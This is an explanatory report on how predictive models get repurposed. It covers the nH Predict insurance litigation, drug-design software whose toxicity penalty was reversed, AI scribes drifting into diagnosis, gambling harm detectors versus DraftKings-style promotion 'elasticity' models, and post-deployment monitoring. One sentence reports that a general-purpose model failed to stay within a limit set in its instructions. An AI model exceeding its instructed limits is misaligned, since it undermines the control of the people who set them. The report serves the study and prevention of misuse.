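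The same filing acknowledges that coordinators use the tool to help decide when to review whether a stay is still medically necessary. A review can lead to a referral to a physician, who may end coverage. The forecast could therefore affect when coverage ends even if no physician saw the forecast. Whether that counts as a new decision depends on how closely the reviews follow the forecast and how independent they are.

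InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* relays a more serious claim from an investigation by the news site STAT. Internal documents reportedly showed that managers had set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. If so, managers were using the forecast as a limit on stays. Such a goal would also make any later check of the tool's accuracy unreliable, because staff would be making the forecasts come true.

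The lawsuit's widely quoted "90% error rate" is weaker evidence than it looks. It is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and Potter reports that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. In 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98% of all the denials could have been wrong. High reversal rates are also common in the industry. Potter reports that patients won more than 80% of their appeals against Medicare Advantage insurers' refusals to authorise care in 2023, though many of those refusals concerned other kinds of care.

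The other statistic comes from a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. UnitedHealth's plans began using both in July 2019, so the increase could have come from naviHealth's reviewers, the nH Predict tool or both.

No court has decided whether the allegation is true. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims, ruling that the federal Medicare Act overrides them. He let two contract claims proceed, which depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) expressly postponed the question of whether nH Predict made those decisions.

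That order required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the tool's design and goals, the company's internal AI review board, and how it evaluated and paid care coordinators. It did not require the source code or the underlying data, which the court considered irrelevant to the contract claims. In a dispute over a changed decision, staff targets and training materials are probably more informative than code, because the code could be the same under either side's account.

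In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026), filed in August, the plaintiffs argue that customers overpaid for their insurance because they didn't get the promised review. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of other members. She expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

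### A reversed objective

Some systems search for outputs that score well on an objective, which usually rewards some properties and penalises others. If someone turns a penalty into a reward, the system searches for what it used to avoid. Both versions depend on predicting the harm well, so improving the safe version can also improve the reversed one.

In 2021, the organisers of a biennial arms control conference in Switzerland invited the drug company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to speak about how people might misuse AI for drug discovery. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that, to prepare, the company's researchers took software that penalised toxicity when designing drugs and made it reward toxicity instead. Within hours, the software had generated about 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly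 toxic. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues published an account of the experiment in 2022 as a warning.

Nobody made any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, points out that the exercise therefore showed how easily someone could redirect such a system, not that these molecules were toxic. Making a weapon would take much more than a list of predictions. The exercise is a borderline case of malicious misuse, since the researchers gave the software a harmful goal to warn people about it.

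The change took this company little effort because it already had the software, the expertise and control over the objective. An outsider who could only submit requests to a finished service might not be able to alter the objective. Urbina and colleagues therefore recommended offering models through a controlled interface and supplying code and data on request. This helps less when the service returns a score for anything a user submits, because the user can generate many candidates and keep those with the worst scores.

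Reversing a model's objective leaves a record in the system's settings and outputs, but someone has to recognise what that record means. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* describes the exercise as eerily similar to the company's everyday work. An outside observer who saw only how much computing was used would have had little reason to suspect anything.

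### Retraining on a new target

A neural network typically turns its input into an internal summary, a long list of numbers, and a final step turns that summary into a prediction. An engineer can keep the part that produces the summary and train a new final step on a different outcome. The hospital's finance department, for example, could collect records of unpaid bills and retrain the readmission model to predict which patients won't pay. Illness, age and previous admissions may help predict both readmission and unpaid bills.

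This takes much less data than starting again. If the summary contains 500 numbers, a simple final step has only 501 weights to learn, so a few thousand labelled patients may be enough even if the original model learned from millions. The engineer still needs the model's weights, or at least access to its summaries, and records of the new outcome.

The original validation doesn't carry over, because the output now means something else. An AUC of 0.88 for predicting readmission doesn't measure how well the model predicts unpaid bills. Some of the model's weaknesses may remain, however. If the internal summary represents a small group of patients poorly, the new final step will have poor information about them too.

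Retraining usually leaves more evidence than the other routes, including a new model file, a record of the training run and a dataset of labels. The training record alone can be ambiguous, because Shen and colleagues list fine-tuning (further training) among the methods for correcting a model after deployment. The labels are more revealing, since a readmission model would not be trained to predict a column headed "unpaid balance". But whoever retrains the model holds these records, so if the weights are public, the original developer may never learn that it happened.

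### A new instruction to a general model

Repurposing a general-purpose model doesn't require collecting labels or altering weights. The hospital could give the model a patient's record and ask whether the patient is likely to return, then replace the question with one about unpaid bills. The change takes a few minutes, and the model's name, version and possibly the supplier's invoice stay the same. If the hospital doesn't keep old instructions, the model's answers may be the only remaining evidence of the change.

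AI scribes show how small the step to a new use can be. The language model that summarises a consultation can also suggest what the patient might have. According to GovTech Review's *TGA focusing on the therapeutic use of AI in health care*, Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), does not class a scribe as a medical device if it only transcribes and translates conversations into written records. The scribe becomes a medical device if it analyses or interprets the conversations, for instance by producing a diagnosis or treatment recommendation that the practitioner did not state.

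Yesil (2026), in *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules*, reports that the TGA examined 12 AI scribes and found that eight had functions that met the definition of a medical device. None of the suppliers had registered its product as a device, and they relied on disclaimers instead. Tracey Duffy, a senior TGA official, said the regulator was moving to compliance action after a year of discussions with companies (The Medical Republic, *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns*, 2026).

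These findings don't show how each vendor added its functions. Rewriting the model's instructions would be the easiest way, but some vendors may have built separate components or planned the functions from the start. The twelve products may also not represent the market. Stanciuc, for example, counts 27 scribes in use in England, none of them regulated as a medical device.

Even a good test of transcription can't validate a scribe for suggesting diagnoses. Testers compare the scribe's note with what people said in the room, so a suggested diagnosis that nobody mentioned counts as an error, even if it's correct. To validate the diagnosis, testers would have to find out what was wrong with the patient.

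Who makes the change can also matter. The Therapeutic Goods Administration's *Software and AI compliance and reforms* (2026) treats the manufacturer's intended purpose as the critical question. A vendor that adds a button for suggested diagnoses has shown that it intends the product to suggest diagnoses. If a doctor types "what else could this be?" into a box meant for formatting requests, the result may be the same, but this is closer to off-label use and the vendor's intention is less clear.

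### How much of this is due to versatility

Most of the examples above do not depend on the large, versatile models that Samsel and colleagues connect with repurposing. nH Predict forecasts the course of a patient's care, the cost algorithms predict spending, and Urbina and colleagues used specialised drug-design software. The gambling risk score in a marketing team's spreadsheet doesn't need a versatile model either. So a company can't rule out repurposing by choosing a narrow model.

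Giving an existing score a new use can be easier than rewriting an instruction, because nobody has to change the system. A general-purpose model may refuse a plainly harmful request, which a narrow model cannot do, but Weissman and colleagues' experiment showed that a model can fail to stay within a limit set in its instructions.

Versatility makes a bigger difference to the range of possible new aims. A readmission score is useful only for decisions in which the risk of readmission matters. Managers can use it to help refuse patients rehabilitation places, but it can't write a marketing letter or work out from a doctor's notes which patients are thinking of suing. To predict lawsuits, the hospital would have to collect past cases and retrain a narrow system, whereas it would only have to prompt a general-purpose model.

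Retraining a model for a new aim requires records, which makes repurposing harder but also lets engineers test the result by holding some of the records back. Repurposing a model with a new instruction doesn't require those records, so a hospital can start using the model's predictions about lawsuits without any known outcomes to check them against. The answers may be fluent and plausible even if they are no more accurate than guesses.

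Versatility also makes a change of aim harder to notice. If the readmission model starts to predict unpaid bills, its output has a new name and probably a new destination. But a general-purpose assistant may produce thousands of different documents every day, so a new kind doesn't stand out. Restricting the assistant to one fixed job, as with the monthly table of account figures, makes a change easier to notice.

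### When a new use is foreseeable

Manufacturers in the EU have to plan for foreseeable misuse, so they need a way to decide which new uses are foreseeable, and it can't depend only on what the developer happened to think of. Urbina and colleagues had spent decades using computers to improve human health, and wrote of misuse that "the thought had never previously struck us". They explained that their field doesn't train people to consider it. Yet once the conference prompted them to explore the question, they could answer it with software they already had. Someone assigned to look for misuse could probably have foreseen this use.

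That judgement is easier in hindsight. A fairer approach is to ask, before release, who will have access to the system's output, what they could gain from using it differently and how much work that would take. An insurer can save money when a nursing stay ends sooner, so an insurer with a forecast of the length of stay has an obvious reason to use it as a limit. This was foreseeable whether or not UnitedHealth did it. Scribe vendors have a similar incentive, because doctors may pay more for a product that suggests diagnoses and the underlying model can already produce them.

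Once a way of repurposing a model has been publicized, companies also have less excuse for not expecting it. After 2022, a developer of drug-design software could hardly argue that nobody had thought of reversing the objective. The TGA's review puts scribe vendors in much the same position.

These questions are less helpful for a general-purpose model, because so many uses take little effort and most would benefit somebody. As with the lung-cancer tool that accepts free text, the list of foreseeable misuses is too long to be much help. Shen and colleagues ask whether a label could bar a model from specific uses, such as designing biochemical weapons with open drug-discovery software, and treat this as an unsolved problem. Even if such a label worked, someone would have to decide which uses to put on it.

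It's more practical to predict groups of uses that share a harm and a possible safeguard. For a scribe, one group might be "judgements about what is wrong with this patient", which covers diagnoses, urgency ratings and suggestions for further tests. The vendor can decide whether the product should answer such requests without predicting how each one will be worded.

The Therapeutic Goods Administration's *Digital Scribes* tells vendors to check whether each new feature meets the definition of a medical device and, if it does, to apply for registration before supplying it. This check covers a new button for suggested diagnoses, but it may not cover a doctor's request for a diagnosis in an existing text box, because the vendor has added no feature. A vendor that gives doctors a text box can still expect some of them to use it this way.

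## From detecting gambling harm to encouraging spending

An online gambling operator has the data to build a harm detector. Staff who protect customers could use it to identify who is likely to lose heavily, and so could the marketing department. The operator has a reason to use it for marketing, because its revenue is the money its customers lose. Americans bet nearly $167 billion on sports in 2025 and lost nearly $17 billion of it, according to *運動博彩AI應用惹議 麻州監管機構啟動全面評估* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese news report about gambling regulation in Massachusetts.

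### How a detector works

An engineer starts by turning each customer's recent account activity into a row of numbers, such as total deposits, average stake and hours of play. Some signs of harm are easy to count. For example, the account records each time a customer asks to withdraw money and then cancels the request to keep betting. In the Washington Examiner's *AI tools offer earlier detection of problem gambling*, Anthony D'Angelo, head of responsible gaming at the US bookmaker Fanatics, says that frequent cancellations and a lot of "insufficient funds" would raise a customer's risk score.

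Chasing losses means betting more to win back money just lost. It is harder to measure because an account doesn't record why someone placed a bet. The engineer has to use a substitute, such as how much the customer's stake rises after a loss, or how often they deposit again within minutes of emptying the account. The substitute will also pick up some people who aren't chasing losses, like a football fan who loses a small bet on the semi-final and places a larger one on the final.

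Customers' messages to support staff can contain information missing from the numerical data, such as mentions of debts or an argument at home. A language model can pick out these customers, and Fanatics uses such models to look for signs of distress and alert its specialists.

The engineer also needs labels, which record whether each customer in the training data was coming to harm. Self-exclusion is a convenient label because the operator knows exactly who did it and when, but it misses many people who come to harm and includes some who are just annoyed with the site. A questionnaire measures harm more directly. The Problem Gambling Severity Index has nine questions, including one about whether the person has bet more than they could afford to lose. Samsel and colleagues describe a 15-item alternative, the Problem and Pathological Gambling Measure. Only customers who agree to answer a questionnaire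 get a label, and they may not answer honestly.

A simple model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Training adjusts the weights until customers with the label tend to get higher probabilities than customers without it. The engineer then tests the model on customers whose records were not used in training.

An input can also reflect a problem that someone has already noticed. A customer who sets a strict deposit limit may already suspect that they have a gambling problem, so a detector that relies on such limits partly detects what the customer already suspects. Epic's sepsis model had a similar weakness when it relied on doctors' antibiotic orders.

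### How accurate the published detectors are

Two Canadian studies illustrate the two kinds of label. Finkenwirth and colleagues (2021) tried to identify which customers of PlayNow, British Columbia's public gambling site, had self-excluded, and their models had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.76. Murch and colleagues (2023) instead used the severity index, matching the answers of 9,145 customers of Quebec's public gambling site to their account records for the preceding year. Their best model had an AUC of 0.84 for identifying people at moderate to high risk of gambling problems.

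The studies also had different customers and inputs, so the difference in results doesn't show that questionnaires make better labels. The Quebec result comes from people who volunteered to answer a survey and covers problems from the same year as the records, so it isn't a forecast. Neither result shows how well a detector would work in later years.

An operator needs to know how many harmed customers a detector would find, which the AUC doesn't directly show. The operator can roughly estimate this from the AUC by assuming that the scores of harmed and unharmed customers follow bell curves of equal width. The table shows the results for a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of unharmed customers.

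| AUC | Share of harmed customers the detector finds |
|---|---|
| 0.65 | 23% |
| 0.76 | 39% |
| 0.84 | 55% |

Most flags would still be false alarms. Samsel and colleagues cite an estimate that 1–3% of adults worldwide have disordered gambling. If 2% of an operator's 10,000 customers were harmed, a detector with an AUC of 0.84 would flag 110 of those 200 people and 980 others, so about one flag in ten would be correct.

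### The case for detection

A detector that is usually wrong about the people it flags can still do good if the operator's response is mild. A message suggesting a deposit limit does little harm to someone flagged by mistake, who can easily ignore it. Suspending an account is more serious, and Fanatics has its staff review an account before deciding whether to suspend it.

Zahra Shakeri, a public health researcher at the University of Toronto who helped write Samsel and colleagues' review, argues in the Washington Examiner for detecting harm early. Traditional safeguards react only after a customer crosses a fixed threshold, such as a limit on spending or session length. Shakeri compares looking only at transactions to diagnosing lung disease by how often someone buys cough drops. She thinks multimodal models, which analyse several types of data together, would detect harm sooner because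 they also use the context of a customer's bets.

Fanatics already uses a risk score from Neccton, a system developed by the gambling researcher Michael Auer. The system combines dozens of behavioural indicators and flags accounts whose activity is changing steadily or quickly. D'Angelo says it makes reviews more consistent but does not diagnose addiction or act by itself. Fanatics doesn't alter Neccton's algorithm, so it can't quietly weaken the detector to get fewer flags, but it still decides what to do with the scores.

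Most people with a gambling problem never seek treatment, so a system that detects them automatically could reach many people a clinic would not. The AUCs from Canada show that account data contains information about harm, but they do not show that anyone lost less money or recovered because an operator acted on a flag. Detectors also miss people. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1427* (2026) links to a report that Betfair's machine-learning risk system failed to flag Luke Ashton before his gambling-related suicide in England in April 2021.

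If a betting app uses a general-purpose model as a chatbot that steps in when a customer shows signs of harm, that customer may also be able to ask it about odds and strategy. Kasra Ghaharian, who directs research at the University of Nevada's International Gaming Institute, expects many more AI betting assistants. He would like regulators to require specific safety evaluations of language models that talk to customers.

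### Risk scores and response scores

Shakeri also warns that companies could repurpose risk-detection models to identify which customers respond most to promotions. She says the important question about AI in gambling is "what objective we allow it to optimize".

Risk and responsiveness are different things, and an engineer would measure them differently.

| | Risk score | Response score |
|---|---|---|
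| What it estimates | How likely a customer is to be coming to harm | How much more a customer would lose if offered a promotion |
| Data for training | Account records with a label for harm | Records of customers who did and did not receive the promotion |
| How to test it | Compare flags with known cases of harm | Offer the promotion to a random half of customers and compare losses |
| Usual purpose | Deciding whom to protect | Deciding whom to send promotions |

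An operator can't directly observe how a promotion changes one customer's losses, because the customer either received it or didn't. The operator therefore sends the promotion to a random sample of customers and trains one model to predict losses among recipients and another to predict losses among everyone else. A customer's response score is the difference between the two models' predictions for that customer. The operator can test the scores by checking whether the promotion increased losses most among the highest-scoring customers.

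A high risk score doesn't always come with a high response score. Someone who bets their whole salary on the day it arrives may be in serious trouble, but a promotion can't make them spend much more because they have no money left. Someone who bets only during the World Cup may respond strongly to a promotion and never come to harm.

The scores can still overlap a great deal. Both may depend on how often people play and how much they lose, and a person who finds it hard to resist a bet may also find it hard to resist a free one. The overlap could be strongest among people who are trying to stop. If a customer suddenly takes a break from gambling, a harm team might conclude that they need to be left alone, while a marketing team might send them an offer.

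If people in trouble do respond more, a response model will select them more often, even if its designers never gave it a harm label. An operator can therefore end up targeting harmed customers either by repurposing a detector or by training a model on revenue and never checking whom it selects.

### The same flags in two uses

An invented example shows what a detector could be worth to each department. An operator has 10,000 customers, and gambling is harming 5% of them, or 500. The operator is considering a promotion that costs $10 per customer. It would bring in an extra $40 from each harmed customer and $8 from each of the others, so the operator would gain $30 on each harmed customer and lose $2 on everyone else.

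The detector has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It therefore flags 400 of the 500 harmed customers and 950 of the other 9,500, or 1,350 people in total. The published detectors would perform worse than this under the bell-curve assumption.

| Who receives the promotion | Harmed recipients | Other recipients | Operator's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 500 | 9,500 | −$4,000 |
| Everyone except flagged customers | 100 | 8,550 | −$14,100 |
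| Only flagged customers | 400 | 950 | +$10,100 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | $0 |

The operator can protect 400 harmed people by withholding the promotion from flagged customers, or earn $10,100 by sending it only to flagged customers. Sending it to everyone would have lost $4,000. The detector's sensitivity, specificity and AUC are identical whether the operator excludes or targets flagged customers, because it flags the same people.

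The risk score works as a response score here because harm is the only thing that affects how customers respond. If r is the probability that a customer is coming to harm, the expected extra revenue from sending them the promotion is

40r + 8(1 − r) = 8 + 32r

This rises steadily with r, so ranking customers by risk gives the same order as ranking them by expected response. The promotion pays for itself when 8 + 32r is greater than 10, that is, when r is above 6.25%.

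Sending the promotion to everyone loses money because only 5% of customers are harmed, but to make a profit the operator only needs to find a group in which just over 6.25% are. Among the flagged customers, the share is about 30%. Even a detector with an AUC of 0.65 would be good enough. By the rough conversion above, it would flag about 115 harmed customers and 950 others, and the promotion would earn about $1,550. The same detector would be a poor safeguard because it would miss about 385 of the 500 harmed customers.

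Improving the detector helps both departments. If its sensitivity rose from 80% to 90% without adding false alarms, the operator could use it to protect another 50 people or to earn another $1,500. The operator could present the improvement as progress in safer gambling, but that would be true only under the policy of protecting people.

The incentive depends on the invented prices. If the promotion brought in $12 from each customer who wasn't coming to harm, the operator would earn $34,000 by sending it to everyone and $13,900 by sending it only to flagged customers, so it would have no reason to use the detector for targeting. It would still have a reason to ignore the detector, because excluding flagged customers would cost it $13,900.

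The example also assumes that harmed customers respond more strongly. If every customer brought in $9.60, the average in the original example, the promotion would lose money on flagged customers too. An operator would have to experiment on its own customers to find out which case applied, and it could do so without checking whether they were being harmed.

### DraftKings' elasticity model

On 19 September 2026, a New York Times investigation reported that DraftKings, a large US betting company, had used experiments and machine learning to decide which customers should get more promotions. A proposed class action filed soon afterwards relies mostly on that article for its account of the model. According to *DraftKings AI Lawsuit Over Targeted Gambling Promotions* (Levine, 2026), the complaint says the newspaper interviewed more than 40 former employees and reviewed internal memos, presentations,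 Slack messages and betting records from the experiments.

The complaint alleges that DraftKings began building the model for its online casino in mid-2023, and similar models for sports betting at around the same time. The casino model used dozens of facts about each customer, including how often they played, their daily balance and how much they typically lost relative to what they wagered. It also used another model's estimate of how likely the customer was to stop gambling. The casino model gave higher scores to customers it predicted would lose more for each promotion they received.

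Defector's *The Gambling Companies Need Their Customers' Misery* (2026), a commentary highly critical of the gambling industry, quotes the Times at length. DraftKings staff called the score "elasticity", the economists' term for how strongly one thing responds to a change in another. The model updated it weekly. The company labeled customers with below-average scores "inelastic" and marked them for fewer incentives. The complaint alleges that "elastic" customers got extra emails, texts, notifications and offers.

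Jayden Butts, a former data analyst, had a job testing the casino model on real customers. He told the Times that what mattered was whether a customer would bring in more money than the company gave them. If so, he said, the company would "open the floodgates". This is the same comparison as in the invented example, where the operator gives a harmed customer $10 and gets $40 back.

The reported model was therefore a response score, and DraftKings reportedly built it for promotions from the start. Nobody has shown that the company turned a harm-detection tool into one for encouraging spending, so this is not a proven case of the repurposing that Shakeri warned about. It does show that a company can have a reason to build a response model directly, without repurposing a detector.

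The reporting also doesn't establish how much the elastic customers overlapped with customers who had a gambling problem. A casino's revenue is its customers' losses, so a model that predicts the revenue from a promotion also predicts how much customers will lose. A wealthy customer who can afford the losses could have a high score. But two other former employees told the Times they had warned that such efforts might exploit problem gamblers, and were told not to add protections. If their account is accurate, the company knew about the possible overlap and chose not to guard against it.

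### The harm model that DraftKings shelved

DraftKings employees had also tried to build a detector. Jake Shannin, a member of the team, told the Times it was "possible even with simple rules" to predict better than guessing which customers would need an intervention. In early 2025, the team was due to present its model to company officials, including Lori Kalani, the chief responsible gambling officer, but the meeting was cancelled on the day. Two former employees said the company had shelved two other attempts to build similar algorithms.

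Kalani said company leaders made a "collective decision" not to use predictive technology for problem gambling, because they had concluded it "wasn't evidence-based". The company considered its existing system a "better methodology".

That decision is hard to judge because the model's test results are not public. "Better than guessing" is a low standard, since any AUC above 0.5 meets it, and a company could reasonably refuse to restrict customers' accounts on the basis of a weak model. But the Canadian results are evidence that account data can help identify people with gambling problems, so it would be wrong to reject all such prediction as lacking evidence. DraftKings could have tried the model with a mild response, such as leaving flagged customers out of promotions, and measured what happened.

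Evidence for the promotion model was easier to gather, because the company could send offers to some customers and see within weeks whether they lost more. Evidence of harm takes longer to collect and requires asking customers about their lives. A company that accepts only the easiest evidence to gather will tend to approve models of revenue and reject models of harm, even if nobody intends this.

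The promotion model probably didn't grow out of the harm model that Shannin described, because DraftKings had reportedly begun work on the promotion model about a year and a half before his team was due to present. The harm model's absence may matter more, because the company could have used a risk score to identify which elastic customers were likely to be in trouble. An operator that decides against building a detector because it might be repurposed can still target people who are coming to harm, and has one less way to notice that it is doing so.

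DraftKings rejects any claim that its marketing is unfair or improperly targets customers, 方 reports. Kalani told the Times that the tools former employees described were no different from those other companies use to attract customers. She also argued that customers who bet within their means are paying for entertainment. The comparison fairly describes the technique, since an online shop could use the same kind of model to decide who gets a discount code. But the effects may be more harmful in gambling, because a shop's customer receives goods for the extra money, while a gambler who responds to a promotion may already be unable to stop.

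### What happened to a reporter who bet recklessly

A week after the Times article, the news organisation ProPublica published a test of DraftKings from the customer's side. *I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP* (Pearson and Alcantara, 2026) describes how the reporter Jake Pearson spent ten weeks betting like someone with a gambling problem. He had previously been a cautious bettor who might risk $40, and he lost $10,000 over the ten weeks.

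About a week into the test, Pearson lost $1,800 on basketball in one night by increasing his bets to recover his losses. The next day, DraftKings invited him to its "VIP Showcase", a trial for its programme of rewards for valued customers. His first message about responsible gambling came after he had lost thousands of dollars, but DraftKings sent it because the law required it, not because of how he had been betting. He clicked "I Understand" and kept betting.

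The promotions continued as his betting became more erratic. During the French Open he placed 64 bets in two hours from his office chair, and he received an offer on his phone to boost his profits if he bet on tennis. He played 500 rounds of blackjack in one weekend, about half of all the bets he made in the ten weeks. Pearson (2026) adds in a later article, *Federal and State Officials Ramp Up Scrutiny of DraftKings*, that the app kept encouraging him to bet even after he had turned on tools meant to slow him down.

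One account isn't enough to establish how often this happens. The test also couldn't reveal which system had chosen Pearson, because a simple rule that invites anyone who loses more than a certain amount in a week would have produced the same email as an elasticity score. The result is better evidence about the company's safeguards. Pearson chased losses, a well-known sign of problem gambling, on a scale that even a basic detector should have flagged, and whatever DraftKings was monitoring didn't prevent the invitation.

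### The report on FanDuel

CBS News published a report on FanDuel, DraftKings' main rival, the day after the Times article. According to Defector, a former FanDuel employee told CBS that the company used customer data to find people who were taking a break from gambling and entice them back. He also claimed that it didn't cut off problem gamblers. He recalled colleagues saying they knew what they should do but didn't want to slow down customers' betting.

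This is one person's account, and many businesses contact customers who have stopped buying. The practice is more troubling in gambling because a break may be an attempt to quit. The model DraftKings reportedly built also took into account how likely each customer was to stop. Neither company would have needed a risk score to reach people trying to quit, since a list of recently inactive customers would include many of them.

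Joe Maloney, president of the Sports Betting Alliance, an industry group, replied that problem gamblers are rare and that FanDuel offers tools for setting limits on bets and deposits. Those tools are less useful to customers who don't recognise that they have a problem, and identifying those customers is the main reason for having a detector.

### Lawsuits over targeted promotions

The proposed class action *Vest v. DraftKings* began in federal court in Massachusetts on 30 September 2026. The plaintiff is a West Virginia resident who bets thousands of dollars a year. He says the company sent him at least about 70 messages in roughly 30 days, and that some of its offers arrived after he had gone a few days without betting.

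His legal argument concerns a change in how DraftKings used data. In its privacy notices, the company says that it may use customers' information to "assess whether you are responsibly playing", and that it may send help to people who seem to have a problem. The complaint alleges that DraftKings used the same information for the opposite purpose and never told customers. This is closer to repurposing than anything in the account of how the model was built, because the company allegedly gathered the data partly for protection and then used it for promotion. The word "may" could weaken the argument, since it lets the company check on customers without clearly promising that it will. By early October the court had not ruled on any of the allegations or certified a class.

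An older lawsuit makes a more direct accusation. On 3 April 2025, the city of Baltimore sued DraftKings and FanDuel, alleging that they used machine learning, personalised promotions, push notifications and VIP programmes to exploit vulnerable bettors. According to Legal Sports Report's *City Of Baltimore Sues DraftKings, FanDuel Over MD Sports Betting Practices*, the complaint alleges that the companies search their data for people with a gambling disorder and then take as much money from them as possible. If so, the companies would be using predictions of harm to choose whom to exploit, though they could have made those predictions without ever building a detector to protect anyone. FanDuel said it was confident that it complied with all laws, and DraftKings declined to comment.

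Baltimore wants civil fines and an order to stop the practices, but not damages. Its case has been stuck on which court should hear it. The companies moved it to federal court, but on 10 November 2025 Judge Stephanie Gallagher sent it back to state court, where all sides agree that the city has an advantage, according to The Daily Record's *Baltimore’s lawsuit against DraftKings sent back to state court* (2025). In March 2026 the companies urged a federal appeals court to reverse Gallagher's decision, as Briseño (2026) reports in *DraftKings, FanDuel Seek Federal Court For Baltimore Suit*. By then, almost a year after the city sued, the parties had yet to test its claims about the algorithms.

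Other plaintiffs are challenging the products more broadly. In July 2026, DraftKings and FanDuel asked a Philadelphia court to dismiss a lawsuit alleging that their practices had contributed to two gamblers' addictions (Dawson, 2026, *FanDuel and DraftKings move to dismiss Philadelphia gambling addiction lawsuit*). Three bettors from New Orleans have since filed a proposed class action that calls both companies' apps defective products (Tupikova, 2026, *FanDuel and DraftKings Sued in Louisiana Over Betting App Design*). A product-defect claim may not require proof that a company repurposed anything, since an app can be dangerous even if every part of it works as its designers intended.

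### Regulators' inquiries and DraftKings' answer to Congress

Regulators can ask for internal records before a lawsuit reaches that stage. On 24 September 2026, the Massachusetts Gaming Commission announced a review of how every sports betting operator in the state uses AI and machine learning. Its chair, Jordan Maynard, also told the commission's executive director to contact DraftKings about the details in the Times article. Commissioner Paul Brodeur reportedly found the article disturbing but pointed out that businesses of all kinds use similar technology on their customers. The commission had already hired the International Gaming Institute in November 2025 to study AI in gambling, including marketing and tools for protecting players.

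Maine's regulators are also monitoring DraftKings' use of AI, according to ReadWrite's *DraftKings AI* (2026). On 15 October, Louisiana's Gaming Control Board postponed the renewal of DraftKings' five-year licence, partly because of the articles in the Times and ProPublica. It gave the company a four-month permit while investigators look into the matter. Ohio's regulators have proposed limiting when betting apps can send advertisements to customers who have turned on responsible gambling tools, which would directly address one of ProPublica's findings.

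Three Democrats in Congress, including Senator Richard Blumenthal, had been questioning FanDuel about its VIP programme since August. In October they sent questions to DraftKings, BetMGM, Caesars and Fanatics, and to the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, according to *Blumenthal Widens VIP Probe to Sportsbooks, Kalshi and Polymarket* (Tupikova, 2026).

DraftKings had replied to the lawmakers by early November. *DraftKings Rejects VIP Targeting Claims in Congress Reply* (Mitic, 2026) reports that the company said its VIP programme does not target problem gamblers, and described its safeguards, its checks involving VIP hosts (the staff who look after VIP customers) and its limits on the use of AI. The company also denied targeting customers who are likely to lose, but it withheld figures on losses and revenue, according to *DraftKings Tells Congress It Does Not Target Losing Bettors*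 (Tupikova, 2026).

Those figures matter because even a sincere denial about whom a company targets doesn't show who receives its promotions. In the invented example, an operator could choose customers only by expected revenue, with no label for harm in its systems, and about 30% of those it chose could be suffering harm, compared with 5% of its customers overall. To find out whether something similar happens at DraftKings, the lawmakers would need to know how promotions and losses are distributed among customers with and without signs of a gambling problem.

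## What monitoring can detect about performance

An operator that uses its harm detector only to protect customers still has to check whether it keeps working, because customers and games change and software breaks after the detector has been tested. The operator can watch six kinds of signal, which arrive at very different speeds. Signals that arrive sooner generally provide less evidence about whether anyone came to harm.

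| Signal | When it arrives | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| System faults | Minutes to days | Crashes, missing data, a detector that has stopped running | Wrong scores from a system that runs normally |
| Changes in inputs | Days to weeks | New kinds of customer, patient or equipment | Whether the change affects accuracy |
| Changes in outputs | Days to weeks | A shift in how many people the system flags | Errors that cancel out in the total |
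| User overrides | Days to weeks | Results that staff can see are wrong | Mistakes that staff don't notice |
| Confirmed outcomes | Months | Sensitivity and specificity | Small or recent falls, and harm that staff prevented |
| Incident reports | Months to years | Serious failures that someone linked to the system | Failures that nobody noticed or reported |

### System faults

The Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, monitors 17 imaging algorithms that its staff developed, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. A weekly email lists how often each algorithm ran, and for two of them the number dropped to zero (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026, *State of the AI*).

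One of the two algorithms maps nerve pathways in the brain. It received scans based on a text description attached to each series of images, and someone had changed the description. The other outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, and a change to the hospital's computer systems had stopped scans from reaching it. The team repaired the link to the first algorithm and retired the second because another model could do the same job. Neither algorithm had become less accurate, so checking their accuracy on past cases would not have revealed either problem.

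A run count is easy to collect but shows only that the software ran. Cook and colleagues distinguish technical failures, in which the software produces no output, from algorithmic failures, in which the output is useless, such as an outline in the wrong part of the image. Someone usually has to look at the image to notice an algorithmic failure. In the gambling case, a broken data feed might record every customer's deposits as zero, and the detector would still run on schedule but give everyone a low score.

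### Changes in inputs

The operator could catch the broken feed by monitoring the inputs. A drift detector compares a recent batch of inputs with an older one and calculates how unlikely the difference would be if nothing had changed. The operator can run it every week because it doesn't require data on who came to harm.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested monitoring on a known change, the arrival of COVID-19 in March 2020. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after that date, from a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, and a classifier that looked for 14 conditions. The classifier's average AUC stayed roughly level through the first wave, but a drift detector that combined image features with the classifier's outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay.

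This result could be a success for drift detection or a false alarm, since the classifier's measured accuracy hadn't fallen. Kore and colleagues favour the first reading. A classifier can still recognise its 14 conditions while labelling a new disease as normal, and the average AUC wouldn't show that. They recommend retesting the classifier after a drift alarm.

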